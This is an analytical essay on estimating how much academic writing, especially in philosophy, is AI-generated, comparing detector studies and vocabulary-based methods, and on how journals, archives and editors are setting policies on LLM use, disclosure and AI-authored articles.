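MELD classified most of the flagged sections as polished or paraphrased and fewer than 2% as generated from scratch. If philosophers use LLMs in a similar way, most of Noichl's flagged papers are human drafts that an LLM reworded. But an LLM's draft might look much the same after a person revises it.

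The arXiv papers averaged about four sections. If MELD's flags fell on sections at random, about 69% of four-section papers would have at least one flag in 2026. If MELD flagged either all of a paper's sections or none, the share would be about 25%. In papers with one flagged section, MELD was 1.9 times as likely to flag another as it was on average, so the flags cluster, but not completely, and the actual share is between these limits. The lower limit is twice Noichl's figure. Part of the difference may arise because arXiv also contains papers that no journal has accepted.

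### Submissions and reviews

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, had access to all 6,957 papers submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026, including rejected papers, which outsiders can't see. They ran Pangram on the abstracts, counting a score below 15% as little or no AI writing and one above 70% as mostly written by an LLM. By February 2026 most new submissions scored above 15%. Submissions had grown by 42% since ChatGPT's release, and papers with AI writing accounted for nearly all of the growth.

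Very little of this reached print. Nearly all the articles the journal published scored below 15%, and only a few scored between 15% and 30%. This is partly because the most recent submissions haven't had time to become articles. The rest is mostly due to selection. Of the 4,715 papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, 1,190, or 25%, scored above 30%. Of the 485 that editors invited authors to revise and resubmit, 55, or 11%, scored above 30%. Editors rejected 70% of the papers in the highest band without sending them to referees, compared with 44% in the lowest.

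At *Organization Science*, a paper scoring above 30% was only 0.38 times as likely to get an invitation to revise as one scoring lower. If philosophy editors filter papers with AI text equally strongly, and 12% of the papers they publish contain it, then very roughly 26% of submissions do. That is probably too high, because MELD flags a lot of light polishing, which editors may not filter as strongly. At *Organization Science*, papers scoring between 15% and 30% did at least as well as those with almost no AI writing.

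Authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway may use LLMs more, so the editors may not have been reacting to the AI writing itself. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the difference in outcomes between those with more and less AI writing was no longer statistically significant.

Gartenberg and colleagues traced the papers that *Organization Science* rejected and found that 1.9% of those in the highest band later appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those in the lowest. None of the highest-band papers appeared in a selective journal. The 1.9% is about eight papers, so this is only weak evidence that AI text ends up in less selective journals. If it does, an average over all philosophy journals, like Noichl's, will be higher than the rate at the best ones.

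Their study is also relevant to estimating AI text in dissertations from their abstracts. They scored the full text of about 230 submissions and found that abstracts were a reasonable guide to the group as a whole but often misleading about a single paper. Some papers with almost no AI writing in the abstract had a lot of it in the body.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analyzes the public submissions and reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. Of roughly 19,000 papers, 61% were mostly human-written, and 9% had AI text in more than half of their segments. The reviews had more AI text than the papers. Pangram's EditLens model classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. When tested on reviews from 2022,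 it produced no false positives for fully AI-generated text.

ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports that the organizers ran two detectors on every review and told the editors in charge only about those that both classified as entirely LLM-written. Li and colleagues provide a partial check on Emi's figures with MELD, which flagged 38.6% of the review summaries for the previous year's conference. That is between Emi's 21% for fully generated reviews and more than 50% for reviews with any AI involvement, as one would expect from a detector that counts AI-polished text. Pangram found some AI writing in over 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science*, where reviews had less of it than submissions.

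The NeurIPS position papers are probably the closest of these texts to philosophy, since they argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. In 2026 the track's rules allowed AI only for copyediting and similar minor changes. Even so, Pangram flagged every window in 28.2% of the submissions, up from 8.2% the year before. With windows of about 100 words instead of the usual 250 to 350, it flagged every window in only 2.2% of the papers. But Pangram also missed more AI text with the smaller windows. In a test on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, it missed at least one window in each, so 2.2% is certainly too low a count of heavily AI-written papers.

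In economics, the share of papers containing AI text differs by source even before any editor has seen them. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, found at least one AI-written passage of about 300 words in almost half of the economics papers on arXiv. The share was about a quarter among working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which are written mainly by its affiliated economists. For 2022, the share was almost zero in both groups.

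### Counting words instead of judging papers

Two other methods estimate how much AI text a collection of papers contains without classifying individual papers. Both rely on words that LLMs overuse.

The excess-vocabulary method compares how often a word appears with how often it would have appeared without LLMs. Suppose that, going by the trend up to 2022, 2% of this year's papers should contain "delve", but 10% do. Let q be the expected share, p the observed share, π the share of papers that an LLM processed, and a the share of those that contain the word. Then:

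p = (1 − π) × q + π × a

p − q = π × (a − q)

Since a − q can't be more than 1, π is at least p − q, which is 8% in the example. The method gives only a minimum, because an LLM can process a paper without adding "delve". Combining several words raises a and brings the minimum closer to the true share. In civil engineering, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found that the set of common words that best distinguished 2025 abstracts from 2022 abstracts was "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight". The share of abstracts containing such words was about 25 percentage points higher in 2025.

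The first results were low, with one early count finding signs of LLM phrasing in 1.15% to 1.63% of articles from 2023. For 2024, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found about 730,000 more papers than expected that used at least two of eight marker words, a surplus equal to just over 12% of all papers published worldwide. As a control, the study counted words for colors, whose frequency hardly changed.

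In the newest study, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak applied the method to the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and concluded that 89% of those from the end of 2025 contain an excess of LLM vocabulary. Richard She's count with Pangram for 2025 was only 12.4%. The samples differ, but most of the sevenfold gap probably comes from different definitions of AI use. An LLM that polishes a few sentences can add marker words to a paper without Pangram flagging any passage as AI-written.

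Some of the gap may also come from people who have picked up "delve" from reading AI text. They add to p − q without using an LLM, so the supposed minimum can be too high. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports Topaz and Bahl's objection that a shift in vocabulary isn't a calibrated measure of how many papers involved an LLM.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked the use of 14,484 common English words in scientific papers and found that slightly over a thousand changed systematically after LLMs arrived. Plain words such as "good" and "happen" have declined. The words typical of LLM text change as companies release new models, so a word list from 2023 would miss much of the later AI text.

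Mixture estimation models a collection as a blend of human and LLM writing and finds the proportions that best reproduce its word frequencies. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences, 6% of LLM sentences, and 2% of the sentences in the collection. The LLM share is then (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%. The same formula corrects MELD's flagged share for errors. Here, the single word is a very poor detector, with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 6%. Combining many words makes the estimate much more precise.

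Liang and colleagues used this method to estimate that LLMs had modified up to 17.8% of computer-science abstracts by early 2024, according to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*. A mixture estimate is meant to estimate the share itself, whereas excess vocabulary gives only a minimum. But it requires samples of LLM writing, and if authors use different models or instructions than the researchers did, the 6% in the example is wrong, which makes the estimate wrong too.

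Either method would be a useful check on Noichl's figure, because neither depends on MELD's training. Applying them to full-length philosophy papers would require using rarer words or counting occurrences per thousand words. If 90% of human-written papers already contain "consequently", for example, the share containing it can rise by at most ten percentage points, even if an LLM processes every paper. Noichl's collection would also need to include earlier papers, since the two years from 2021 to 2022 are too short to establish a trend.

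### Invented references

LLMs sometimes cite works that don't exist. Invented references reveal much less AI use than wording does, because authors who check their citations remove the fake ones. But an invented reference is strong evidence that nobody verified part of the paper.

ICLR searched its 2026 submissions for invented references. A program extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked every paper with flagged references. The organizers rejected all papers confirmed to contain invented references. They give no separate count, but they rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for all procedural and content violations combined, so at most 4% of submissions were rejected for invented references.

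Someone could look for fabricated references in philosophy papers by checking them against PhilPapers. False alarms would probably be common, because philosophers cite old editions, translations and unpublished manuscripts. The count would be far below 12% even if Noichl's estimate is right, since an LLM used to polish or translate a finished paper is unlikely to add references.

### The measurements side by side

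Nine of the fourteen results in the table below come from at least three versions of Pangram's detectors, so the table contains less independent evidence than the number of results suggests.

| Text studied | Period | Tool | Rule for counting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published philosophy papers (Noichl) | 2026 | MELD | Score above a threshold that flags 1% of old papers | About 12% |
| US philosophy dissertation abstracts (Weinberg) | 2026, about a quarter of the year's total | Pangram 4.0 | More than 2% AI text | 11.1% |
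| US STEM dissertation abstracts (Gross and colleagues) | January–May 2026 | Pangram 3.3.2 | Classified as AI-written | 29.4% |
| Sections of arXiv papers (Li and colleagues) | January–July 2026 | MELD | Score above a threshold that flags 1% of old sections | 25.4% |
| *Organization Science* submissions (Gartenberg and colleagues) | December 2022–February 2026 | Pangram 3.1 | Abstract scores above 30% | 25% |
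| *Organization Science* reviews (Gartenberg and colleagues) | Early 2026 | Pangram 3.1 | Some AI writing | Over 30% |
| ICLR submissions (Emi) | 2026 conference | Pangram | More than half AI text | 9% |
| ICLR reviews (Emi) | 2026 conference | EditLens (Pangram) | Entirely AI-generated | 21% |
| NeurIPS position papers (NeurIPS) | 2026 submissions | Pangram 3.3.2 | Every window flagged | 28.2% |
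| Economics papers on arXiv (Goldsmith-Pinkham) | By September 2026 | Pangram | At least one window flagged | Almost 50% |
| NBER working papers (Goldsmith-Pinkham) | By September 2026 | Pangram | At least one window flagged | About 25% |
| Papers in all fields (*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*) | 2024 | Excess vocabulary | Surplus of papers with two of eight marker words | Just over 12% |
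| Biomedical full texts (*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*) | End of 2025 | Excess vocabulary | Excess of LLM vocabulary | 89% |
| Computer-science abstracts (Liang and colleagues) | Early 2024 | Mixture estimate | Estimated share that an LLM modified | Up to 17.8% |

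## How philosophy journals and archives respond

To decide what to do with a particular submission, an editor has the journal's rules, whatever the author has declared about AI, and perhaps a suspicion about the prose. The editor can't make that decision from any of these percentages.

### What authors may do

The policies of *Ethics* and BJPS differ most over polishing. The editors of *Ethics* will not consider a paper that an AI authored or co-authored, because an AI can't take responsibility for what the paper asserts. Under the policy, which Daily Nous reproduced, authors commit plagiarism if they present an LLM's sentences or objections as their own. They may use such material if they disclose the tool and how they used it. They may also have to find out who first made an objection, since it could have come from someone's published work. Even then, the editors may find a paper less publishable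 if some of its ideas came from elsewhere. The editors can ban people who break the rules from submitting or refereeing.

Some readers thought this ruled out having ChatGPT reword a clumsy sentence. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, replied in the comments that it didn't. He thinks the words are still the author's own and that using ChatGPT this way isn't dishonest, even without an acknowledgment. He had been stricter in the earlier editorial quoted in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, where he wanted quotation marks around any borrowed AI text and an acknowledgment even for editing.

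BJPS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) is stricter. Authors must declare every use of AI, from first idea to final wording. The editors strongly discourage using it to produce arguments, proofs, examples or summaries of other people's work, or to make a paper more readable. The more an author does any of this, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees. They are more relaxed about preliminary reading lists, code for formal models, and papers that are themselves about AI.

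Authors put a short AI statement directly below the abstract. If they used AI for anything more complex than translation, they must also add a full account with the tools, the dates and the exact wording of the prompts. Someone who polished a paper in a hundred short exchanges over six months would need to have saved them all. The editors call their approach precautionary because they think being too strict is less risky than being too lenient. The policy applies only to new submissions, so it will have little effect on published articles before late 2027.

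The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* is much shorter and stricter. Authors must confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations, and the journal may publicly retract an article if this turns out to be false. The three policies treat the same uses quite differently:

| What the LLM did | *Ethics* | BJPS | Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal |
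|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested an objection | Allowed with disclosure, may count against the paper | Author must declare it and risks desk rejection | Not allowed |
| Polished the author's sentences | Allowed, according to Portmore | Author must declare it and risks desk rejection | Not allowed |
| Translated the paper | No specific rule | Apparently allowed with a declaration | Apparently not allowed |
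| Wrote one section | Allowed with disclosure, may count against the paper | Author must declare it and risks desk rejection | Not allowed |
| Wrote the whole paper | Not allowed | Desk rejection very likely | Not allowed |

The sample statement in BJPS's policy is for a paper that ChatGPT translated from German, which suggests that the editors would consider such a paper. Yet an author who writes in English and has ChatGPT smooth the prose risks a desk rejection, even though smoothing changes far fewer words.

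The two journals that Noichl sampled directly, *Ergo* and *Philosophers' Imprint*, had no rule about AI on their Submissions pages in mid-2026. *Philosophers' Imprint* does reject papers with bibliographic errors, which would include invented references. It also has a backlog of more than a year, which adds to the usual publication delay.

Large publishers mostly ask for disclosure. Cambridge University Press's *Preparing your materials* tells authors to declare and fully describe any use of AI, and not to list an AI as an author. The University of Chicago Press, which publishes *Ethics*, lets its journals set their own rules but prohibits book authors from using AI to write or rewrite text or to generate arguments. The *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy*'s *Norms for publishing with AI* asks referees and editors, as well as authors, to disclose their use of AI. The Open Library of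 Humanities' *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) doesn't require its journals to publish an AI declaration with every article.

### What a declaration costs the author

The author who worried on The Philosophers' Cocoon about admitting to AI polishing had some reason to worry. One person replied that such a declaration would make them view the paper slightly negatively, and that they would much rather review awkward phrasing than prose an AI had smoothed. Another, who referees a lot, had never received a declaration and wished that journals would pass them on to referees.

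A third thought it ridiculous to require disclosure of help that a PhD supervisor might also give. Brian Weatherson made the same point about Portmore's draft guidelines on Daily Nous. Supervisors suggest rewordings to their students, and nobody puts those words in quotation marks. Weatherson thinks anyone who wants quotation marks for a chatbot's rewordings must either demand them for a supervisor's too or hold that a chatbot's help is different in kind. The difference is fairly clear for whole paragraphs, which Weatherson agrees authors should credit, but much harder to see for a single rephrased sentence.

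Leiter Reports' *public choice analysis of the new AI policy at the journal Ethics* (2026) calls the policy basically an honor system that is easy to game. If a declaration makes editors and referees think less of a paper, honest authors do worse than dishonest ones. Disclosure may also favor famous philosophers, because readers who distrust AI may assume that well-known scholars don't use it.

The incentive to declare AI use can be weak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a paper has a 10% chance of acceptance without a declaration and an 8% chance with one. Suppose also that if undeclared use is discovered after publication, the paper is retracted, and that the retraction does as much further damage as losing four other publications. If d is the chance of discovery, staying silent is worth 0.10 × (1 − 5d) publications, compared with 0.08 for declaring. An author does better by staying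 silent whenever d is below 4%. Most authors don't calculate like this, but disclosure was rare in the STEM dissertations that Gross and colleagues studied.

BJPS shares the author's statement with both editors and referees, so this problem fully applies there. If referees saw the statement only after submitting their reports, authors would risk less by being honest, and nothing would be hidden from readers.

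### Screening and confidentiality

BJPS editors are not allowed to run submissions through Pangram, so they can judge how much AI has influenced a text only from the author's declaration and their own reading. The ban does not cover published articles, which anyone can run through Pangram. A false declaration is therefore most likely to be discovered after publication, when the journal may retract the paper for undeclared AI use.

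People disagree about how much harm an upload does. Richard Chappell argued on Daily Nous that confidentiality protects authors from having their ideas stolen and from being judged on unpolished work, and that adding one paper to an LLM's training data creates neither risk. Some services also let users opt out of training. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who edits for a journal, thought the risk was negligible for well over 90% of philosophy papers but real for a few. For example, an AI company might want an early look at a proposed test for AI consciousness, and a referee who uploaded the paper would be giving it to the company without the author's knowledge. Will Conner objected that people who share unpublished work expect others not to pass it on without consent, whether or not doing so causes harm.

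A detector on the journal's own computer would avoid most of this. In a discussion of refereeing on Daily Nous, Weatherson pointed out that an AI running on the user's own device creates no confidentiality risk, while moving a file between devices through cloud storage does. MELD can run on a local computer. It isn't clear whether BJPS would count this as "sharing" a manuscript with AI, but the reason given for the ban, protecting the author's confidentiality and anonymity, would hardly apply.

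The confidentiality rule at *Ethics* covers external services without adequate access controls, so it would permit a local detector. But the editors have agreed not to use AI tools to assess submissions, and a detector is arguably such a tool.

Journals that ran a detector locally would have one advantage over Noichl, because they could set the threshold on their own submissions from 2021 and 2022, including the rejected ones, if they still have the files. Those submissions would represent the people who submit to a journal much better than its published articles do.

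### Rejecting a paper on its score

When the *Dialectica* editors asked in 2024 whether they could reject a paper on a detector's score alone, Mark Taylor defended the idea on Daily Nous. He argued that anyone can submit an AI-written article for free, with a small chance of gaining some prestige. He feared that an already overloaded system would collapse if editors had to read every such paper and reject it on its merits. Taylor thought journals could use an imperfect detector as a stopgap and let authors appeal.

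The workload has grown since then. Schuklenk (2026) reports in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that some authors now send *Bioethics* two or three article-length manuscripts a week, on widely different topics.

The *Dialectica* editors had a good argument against relying on a detector's score. An editor can compare a plagiarized paper with its source, but AI text usually has no original, so neither the editor nor the author can check the score. Rob Hughes compared using unproven detectors to using untested drugs. He added that editors don't need proof of AI use to reject a paper as derivative as LLM prose.

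The evidence for detectors is much better than it was in 2024, but they still flag some human-written papers. At a false positive rate of 1%, a journal that received 800 human-written papers a year would wrongly reject about eight of them, though far fewer at the rate Pangram reports. If every journal used the same detector, a wrongly flagged paper would be rejected everywhere, whereas a paper that gets an unfair referee at one journal will probably get a different referee at the next.

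Schuklenk rejects detectors altogether, calling them unreliable, easy to defeat with light editing, and prone to misclassifying the prose of non-native speakers. He also accuses publishers of using detection as an excuse to train their own AI on submissions. The charge of unreliability looks out of date for the best commercial detectors, at least on text written entirely by an LLM, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. Referees can assess whether an argument is sound but not who wrote the sentences, and anonymous review hides the author from them. He wants each paper to have a guarantor, a named person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they are false.

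A guarantor would give editors someone to hold responsible, but wouldn't reduce the number of submissions, since a person who sends three papers a week can guarantee all of them. Limits on submissions reduce the number more directly. Ergo normally allows each author two submissions a year, while the authors Schuklenk describes would send 100 to 150. Imprint asks for a fee of $50 from people with permanent academic posts and $20 from everyone else, though payment seems to be voluntary. Editors can use either measure without working out who wrote a paper.

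A detector's score is probably most useful as a reason for an editor to look more closely, for example by checking the references or asking the author for earlier drafts. The editor can then reject the paper for a problem the author can see and dispute.

### What editors have received

According to Schuklenk's editorial, quoted on Daily Nous, little made sense in the *Bioethics* submissions he took for machine-generated, and their authors used free email addresses and often gave false university affiliations. The claim about affiliations is reliable because anyone can check it. He also had what he considered strong evidence of machine generation, but his theory that someone was testing the journal's detection systems is a guess.

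Easwaran wrote on Daily Nous that he had suspected AI use in about a dozen papers as an editor, and that only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He realized that another was AI-written only after a referee had reported on it, and he apologized to the referee. About half of these papers argued that AI can't be a knower or give testimony. He doesn't think that anything AI-authored survives the first editorial check. Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers as an editor and as a referee, had never come across one that he thought was good but that looked AI-written. The ones he noticed went on for pages while saying very little.

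Both were describing papers that had made them suspicious. A good paper with well-edited AI text might not have made them suspicious, so their experience doesn't show that such papers are rare. Their experience is also compatible with Noichl's 12%, since he counts papers polished or translated with AI, which neither of them would call AI-authored.

The best-documented case involves a peer-reviewed article by Alexis Demas, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in August 2025. It argued against the Enhanced Games, a sports competition that permits performance-enhancing drugs. In March 2026, *Bioethics* published Ognjen Arandjelović's critique of the article. According to *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (Gibson 2026), Arandjelović argued that the article's reasoning was weak, that some of its references were fabricated, and that others didn't support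 the claims attached to them. He took these problems as clear signs of AI involvement. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* has since retracted the article, according to Daily Nous.

Anyone can verify that a reference doesn't exist, and the retraction is a matter of record. The claim that Demas used AI is a plausible inference, because LLMs are known to invent references, but neither account reports an admission or any direct evidence of how Demas wrote the paper. The case for retraction didn't depend on whether Demas used AI, because invented sources are a serious fault either way.

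In an editorial in the same issue, Schuklenk wrote that *Bioethics* would have stopped the paper before peer review. Its publisher, Wiley, gives editors an automated reference check, which he called highly sophisticated, and he thought that screening for AI-generated content might also have caught the paper. Four months later he called AI detection an emperor with no clothes. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one treats the tools separately, because a reference check lists missing works that a person can look up, while a detector gives only a score.

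### When a referee is suspicious

Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* urges editors to set out clear procedures for referees who think an author has broken the rules. On Daily Nous, Weinberg suggested one:

1. Remember that you may be wrong, or that the author may have disclosed a permitted use.
2. Stop refereeing, since the suspicion may color your judgment of the paper.
3. Collect a few passages that seem AI-written and note why. Don't use a detector.
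4. Send them to the editor.

The editor can see any declaration that the journal hasn't passed on to the referee, which may settle the matter. Weinberg's procedure doesn't cover what to do if the editor and the referee still disagree. One commenter proposed that the referee recommend rejection but refuse to write comments, since the author could feed them back into the LLM to revise the paper. That would be hard on an author who had written the paper without an LLM, so it seems fairer to let the referee withdraw and have the editor find another.

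### Referee reports that look AI-written

Authors have also begun to suspect their referees of using AI. In April 2026, Daily Nous published a letter from a US doctoral student whose paper a well-known philosophy journal had rejected. One referee had recommended rejection, and the other had written a detailed and fairly positive report. Someone who read both reports thought the positive one sounded like AI, and a couple of detectors classified it as entirely AI-generated. In the comments, Daniel Weltman said he was 95% sure he had once received an AI-generated report.

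These are suspicions, and even if the detectors were right about the student's report, they measured only its wording. Easwaran pointed out that a referee could read a paper, write notes and a verdict, and have an LLM turn them into paragraphs. That report might get the same detector score as one from a referee who had not read the paper.

Publishers and journals disagree about whether referees may use AI on their reports. In the policies that Daily Nous quotes, Oxford forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript to a generative AI tool. Elsevier also forbids them to upload their own reports, even to improve the language, because a report may reveal confidential details of the paper. Taylor & Francis allows AI to improve a report's language. At *Ethics*, a referee may not rely on an AI's summary or have AI generate any part of the report, but Portmore sees nothing wrong with using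 it to soften the tone of a finished one. BJPS strongly discourages using AI even to make a report more readable, because editors treat the tone of a report as a signal. Its referees may use AI to check quotations, though they would have to do so without sharing any of the manuscript.

Weatherson defended strict rules by comparing them to speed limits. Some drivers could safely go faster, but a rule that told everyone to drive as fast as is safe would produce worse driving overall. Similarly, AI might improve some reports, but permission to use it for double-checking could lead many referees to let it write the whole report. A commenter calling himself R.R. Urmason replied that lazy referees will ignore a ban, so it only stops conscientious ones from catching more errors. They disagree about how referees would behave under each rule, and neither offered data.

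### PhilSci-Archive's new rule

Archives have no referees, so they have tried to reduce submissions by restricting who can submit, or on what topic. Since 15 June 2026, PhilSci-Archive has accepted papers only from three groups: faculty members, postdocs and graduate students; authors who already have work in the archive; and people whom one of those authors endorses. Its policy page extends the first group to former academics. Endorsers only have to look at the paper briefly and confirm that it is relevant to philosophers of science, not assess its quality, and the moderators can still reject it.

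The rule doesn't mention how papers are written, so a professor can deposit an entirely AI-generated paper without an endorser, but a retired engineer needs one even for a paper written without AI. Anyone who got a low-quality paper into the archive before June also remains eligible.

Two larger archives have taken similar steps. Since 21 January, arXiv has required first-time authors to find an endorser in their field, because an institutional email address is no longer enough (Library Learning Space 2026). According to its director, Cohen (2026), the social science archive SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy. If Easwaran's dozen papers are typical, a similar pause in philosophy would stop about half of the suspicious submissions, but also all the serious work on AI.

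PhilSci-Archive's rule alone could considerably lower the flagged share of drafts. Suppose that in the year before the rule, the archive posted 800 papers by people who would still be eligible and 200 by people who wouldn't, and that MELD flagged 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. The flagged share would be 180 out of 1,000, or 18%, that year and 10% the next, with only the first group left. Some of the excluded authors might also move to PhilArchive and raise the share there.

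A study could avoid this by taking only authors who had a paper in the archive before 2023 and comparing the flagged share of their later deposits before and after the change. The new rule would hardly affect the result, but the study would exclude newcomers, including most current graduate students.

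## The dispute over publishing AI-written philosophy

In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* (PPA) knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written, and the author explained in public how he had made it. Most journals' AI rules deal instead with authors who might hide what an LLM did.

### The Goldstein article

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. On Daily Nous, he compared his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" who writes with a PhD student, as happens in some fields. He focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest. PPA lists Goldstein as the only author. The acknowledgments mention Claude, but the journal prints them at the end, so many readers will learn who wrote the prose only after reading it.

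Goldstein says his goal is "to discover new, important truths", and he thinks using AI well produces more of them. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes PPA's editor, who thought it reasonable to ask whether such articles need more prominent disclosure. The editor hoped the comments on Goldstein's post would help the journal decide on a policy.

Eleven days later, Daily Nous reported that PPA would prohibit AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained that journals spread new knowledge and also identify talented researchers and give them credentials. He argued that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to credential researchers. This reason applies even to a brilliant AI-written article, so the ban is not evidence about the quality of Goldstein's.

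### The case for publishing

A year and a half before the experiment, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, had argued in the journal *Inquiry* that editors should be open to such articles. Their argument is short:

1. The main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread excellent philosophy.
2. An LLM can write an excellent paper, meaning one that is original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. If it can't yet, it may be able to later.
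3. So journals should strongly consider publishing such a paper, and should judge it mainly on its quality and not on its authorship.

They support the first premise with a thought experiment. Bob wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He submits it with a cover letter explaining what happened, and the editors accept the paper before reading the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish it. They would say the same if Bob had produced the text by throwing his laptop down the stairs.

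Lazar's point about credentials is a good reply, and Eva and colleagues anticipated it. In their example, Bob, a terrible philosopher when awake, competes with Maria for a job and has a slightly better publication record than she does. They consider this the hiring committee's problem. Editors don't ask what a publication will do for an author's career, and people would want something like journals even if nobody needed a job.

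That shows journals have a purpose besides providing credentials, which Lazar accepts, but not that philosophy would lose little if they stopped providing them. Bob's case is also very unusual. One sleepwriter wouldn't change what a committee can infer from a publication in PPA, but thousands of philosophers with access to Claude could.

Eva and colleagues suggest a byline that names the LLM along with the people who submitted the paper, as in "Bard via Laura and Bill" (Bard was Google's chatbot). This would solve part of the problem, because readers would still get the article and a committee could decide how much credit Laura and Bill deserve. PPA's experiment didn't include this safeguard, so Goldstein's article looks like any other on a CV.

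Eva and colleagues also want to keep AI-written papers from overwhelming the journals. At least one human sponsor would have to check each paper and vouch for it, and journals would set a limit, such as one sponsored paper per philosopher per year. If LLMs crowded people out of the journals anyway, philosophers could still teach, talk and write for pleasure, much as people still play chess although computers beat them. Universities would hire for teaching instead of publications. Eva and colleagues admit that someone with five of the six publications needed for tenure when this happens might lose out before the criteria change. The long-term adjustment is plausible, but most of the harm would fall on junior philosophers.

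Some of these replies rest on a prediction that now looks less plausible. Eva and colleagues doubted that an LLM would write full-length papers worth publishing "anytime soon". PPA published such a paper eighteen months later, although a philosopher had closely directed the work.

### Who wrote it as evidence of quality

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. In an argument that Daily Nous quotes at length, he says busy readers need some evidence of a text's quality. He holds that human experts think better than LLMs, and that their choice of words reflects things they have noticed without being aware of it. He concludes that an expert's authorship is some evidence that a text deserves attention, and would be even if an LLM had produced exactly the same words.

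He doesn't think an author can restore this evidence by approving an LLM's draft. It is easy to accept a word that is only roughly right when it is already on the page, whereas someone writing from scratch has to choose one. Goldstein did more than accept what the LLM wrote, but for much of the article his contribution was to approve or correct its text.

A commenter called Meme described reading without this evidence. Meme used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and would be worth the effort, but had no such confidence in a difficult passage by Claude.

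Dale E. Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagreed, because published papers vary a lot and the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees. To illustrate when each of them is right with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of papers by experts and 10% of papers by LLMs are worth reading closely, and that referees accept half of the good papers from either group.

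| Share of weak papers that referees accept | Published human papers worth reading | Published LLM papers worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 36% |
| 1% | 96% | 85% |

With very reliable referees, as in the second row, Miller is nearly right. With fallible ones, authorship still tells the reader a lot.

The argument supports a clear label at least as well as it supports a ban, since a reader who knows that an LLM wrote an article can take that into account. The label would be of little use unless it came before the text. A journal that wants its name alone to be enough reason to trust an article would still have a reason to reject AI-written ones. But the argument assumes that experts write better philosophy than LLMs, so it will weaken if LLMs catch up.

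Eli Alshanetsky accepts what Schwitzgebel says about word choice but objects to making it a rule. An editor can trace plagiarism to its source but has no comparable way to verify that a human wrote a paper. He expects journals to rely on pledges and "subjective sniff tests", which would favor authors people already trust and those who know what a given group takes for human prose. Jessie Ewesmont replies that editors can give authors the benefit of the doubt, and that a public ban will discourage some people from submitting AI papers.

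The leading LLMs in the preprint that Weinberg reported on can often recognize AI text, which weakens Alshanetsky's objection a little. But a journal that used these LLMs to enforce its rule might give up the anonymity he wants to protect.

### Safer and more insular

In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Thomas Metcalf predicts that if many or most humanities manuscripts are AI-generated, "safe, technical, and insular" articles will dominate the literature even more than they do now and crowd out radically innovative work. He blames the incentives in academic publishing combined with what LLMs will soon be able to do.

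If a careful reply to a recent article has a better chance of acceptance than a bold new theory, and an LLM can draft the reply in an afternoon, authors who need publications are likely to submit many replies. Eva and colleagues unintentionally support this prediction, since they expect straightforward replies and surveys of existing work to be the first papers LLMs can manage.

They also expect LLMs to identify where philosophers are talking past each other, find overlooked options, and bring in relevant work from other fields, which would make the literature less insular. LLMs could be capable of what both sides predict, but Metcalf's argument depends on what authors will ask them to do, and his prediction seems more likely under the present incentives. Changing those incentives or limiting the number of submissions would address his worry without a ban.

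### By persons, for persons

BJPS bases its policy on the view that philosophy is a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding as well as producing truths. On this view, an article that nobody thought through does not fully serve philosophy's purpose, even if every claim in it is true.

The obvious reply is that readers can gain understanding from an article no matter who wrote it. Philosophy would then still be "for persons", and BJPS would need a separate argument for "by persons", which its policy doesn't give. Herzog (2026), in *The text is not the product*, comes close to BJPS's view. The one virtue she sees in generative AI is that it forces academics to rethink the assumption that their job is to produce texts. Times Higher Education's *In the AI era, the human struggle can no longer be the point of research* defends the opposite position, for the humanities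 as well as the sciences. It compares AI-assisted writing to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The comparison is weak, because scientists can check a predicted shape against a measured one.

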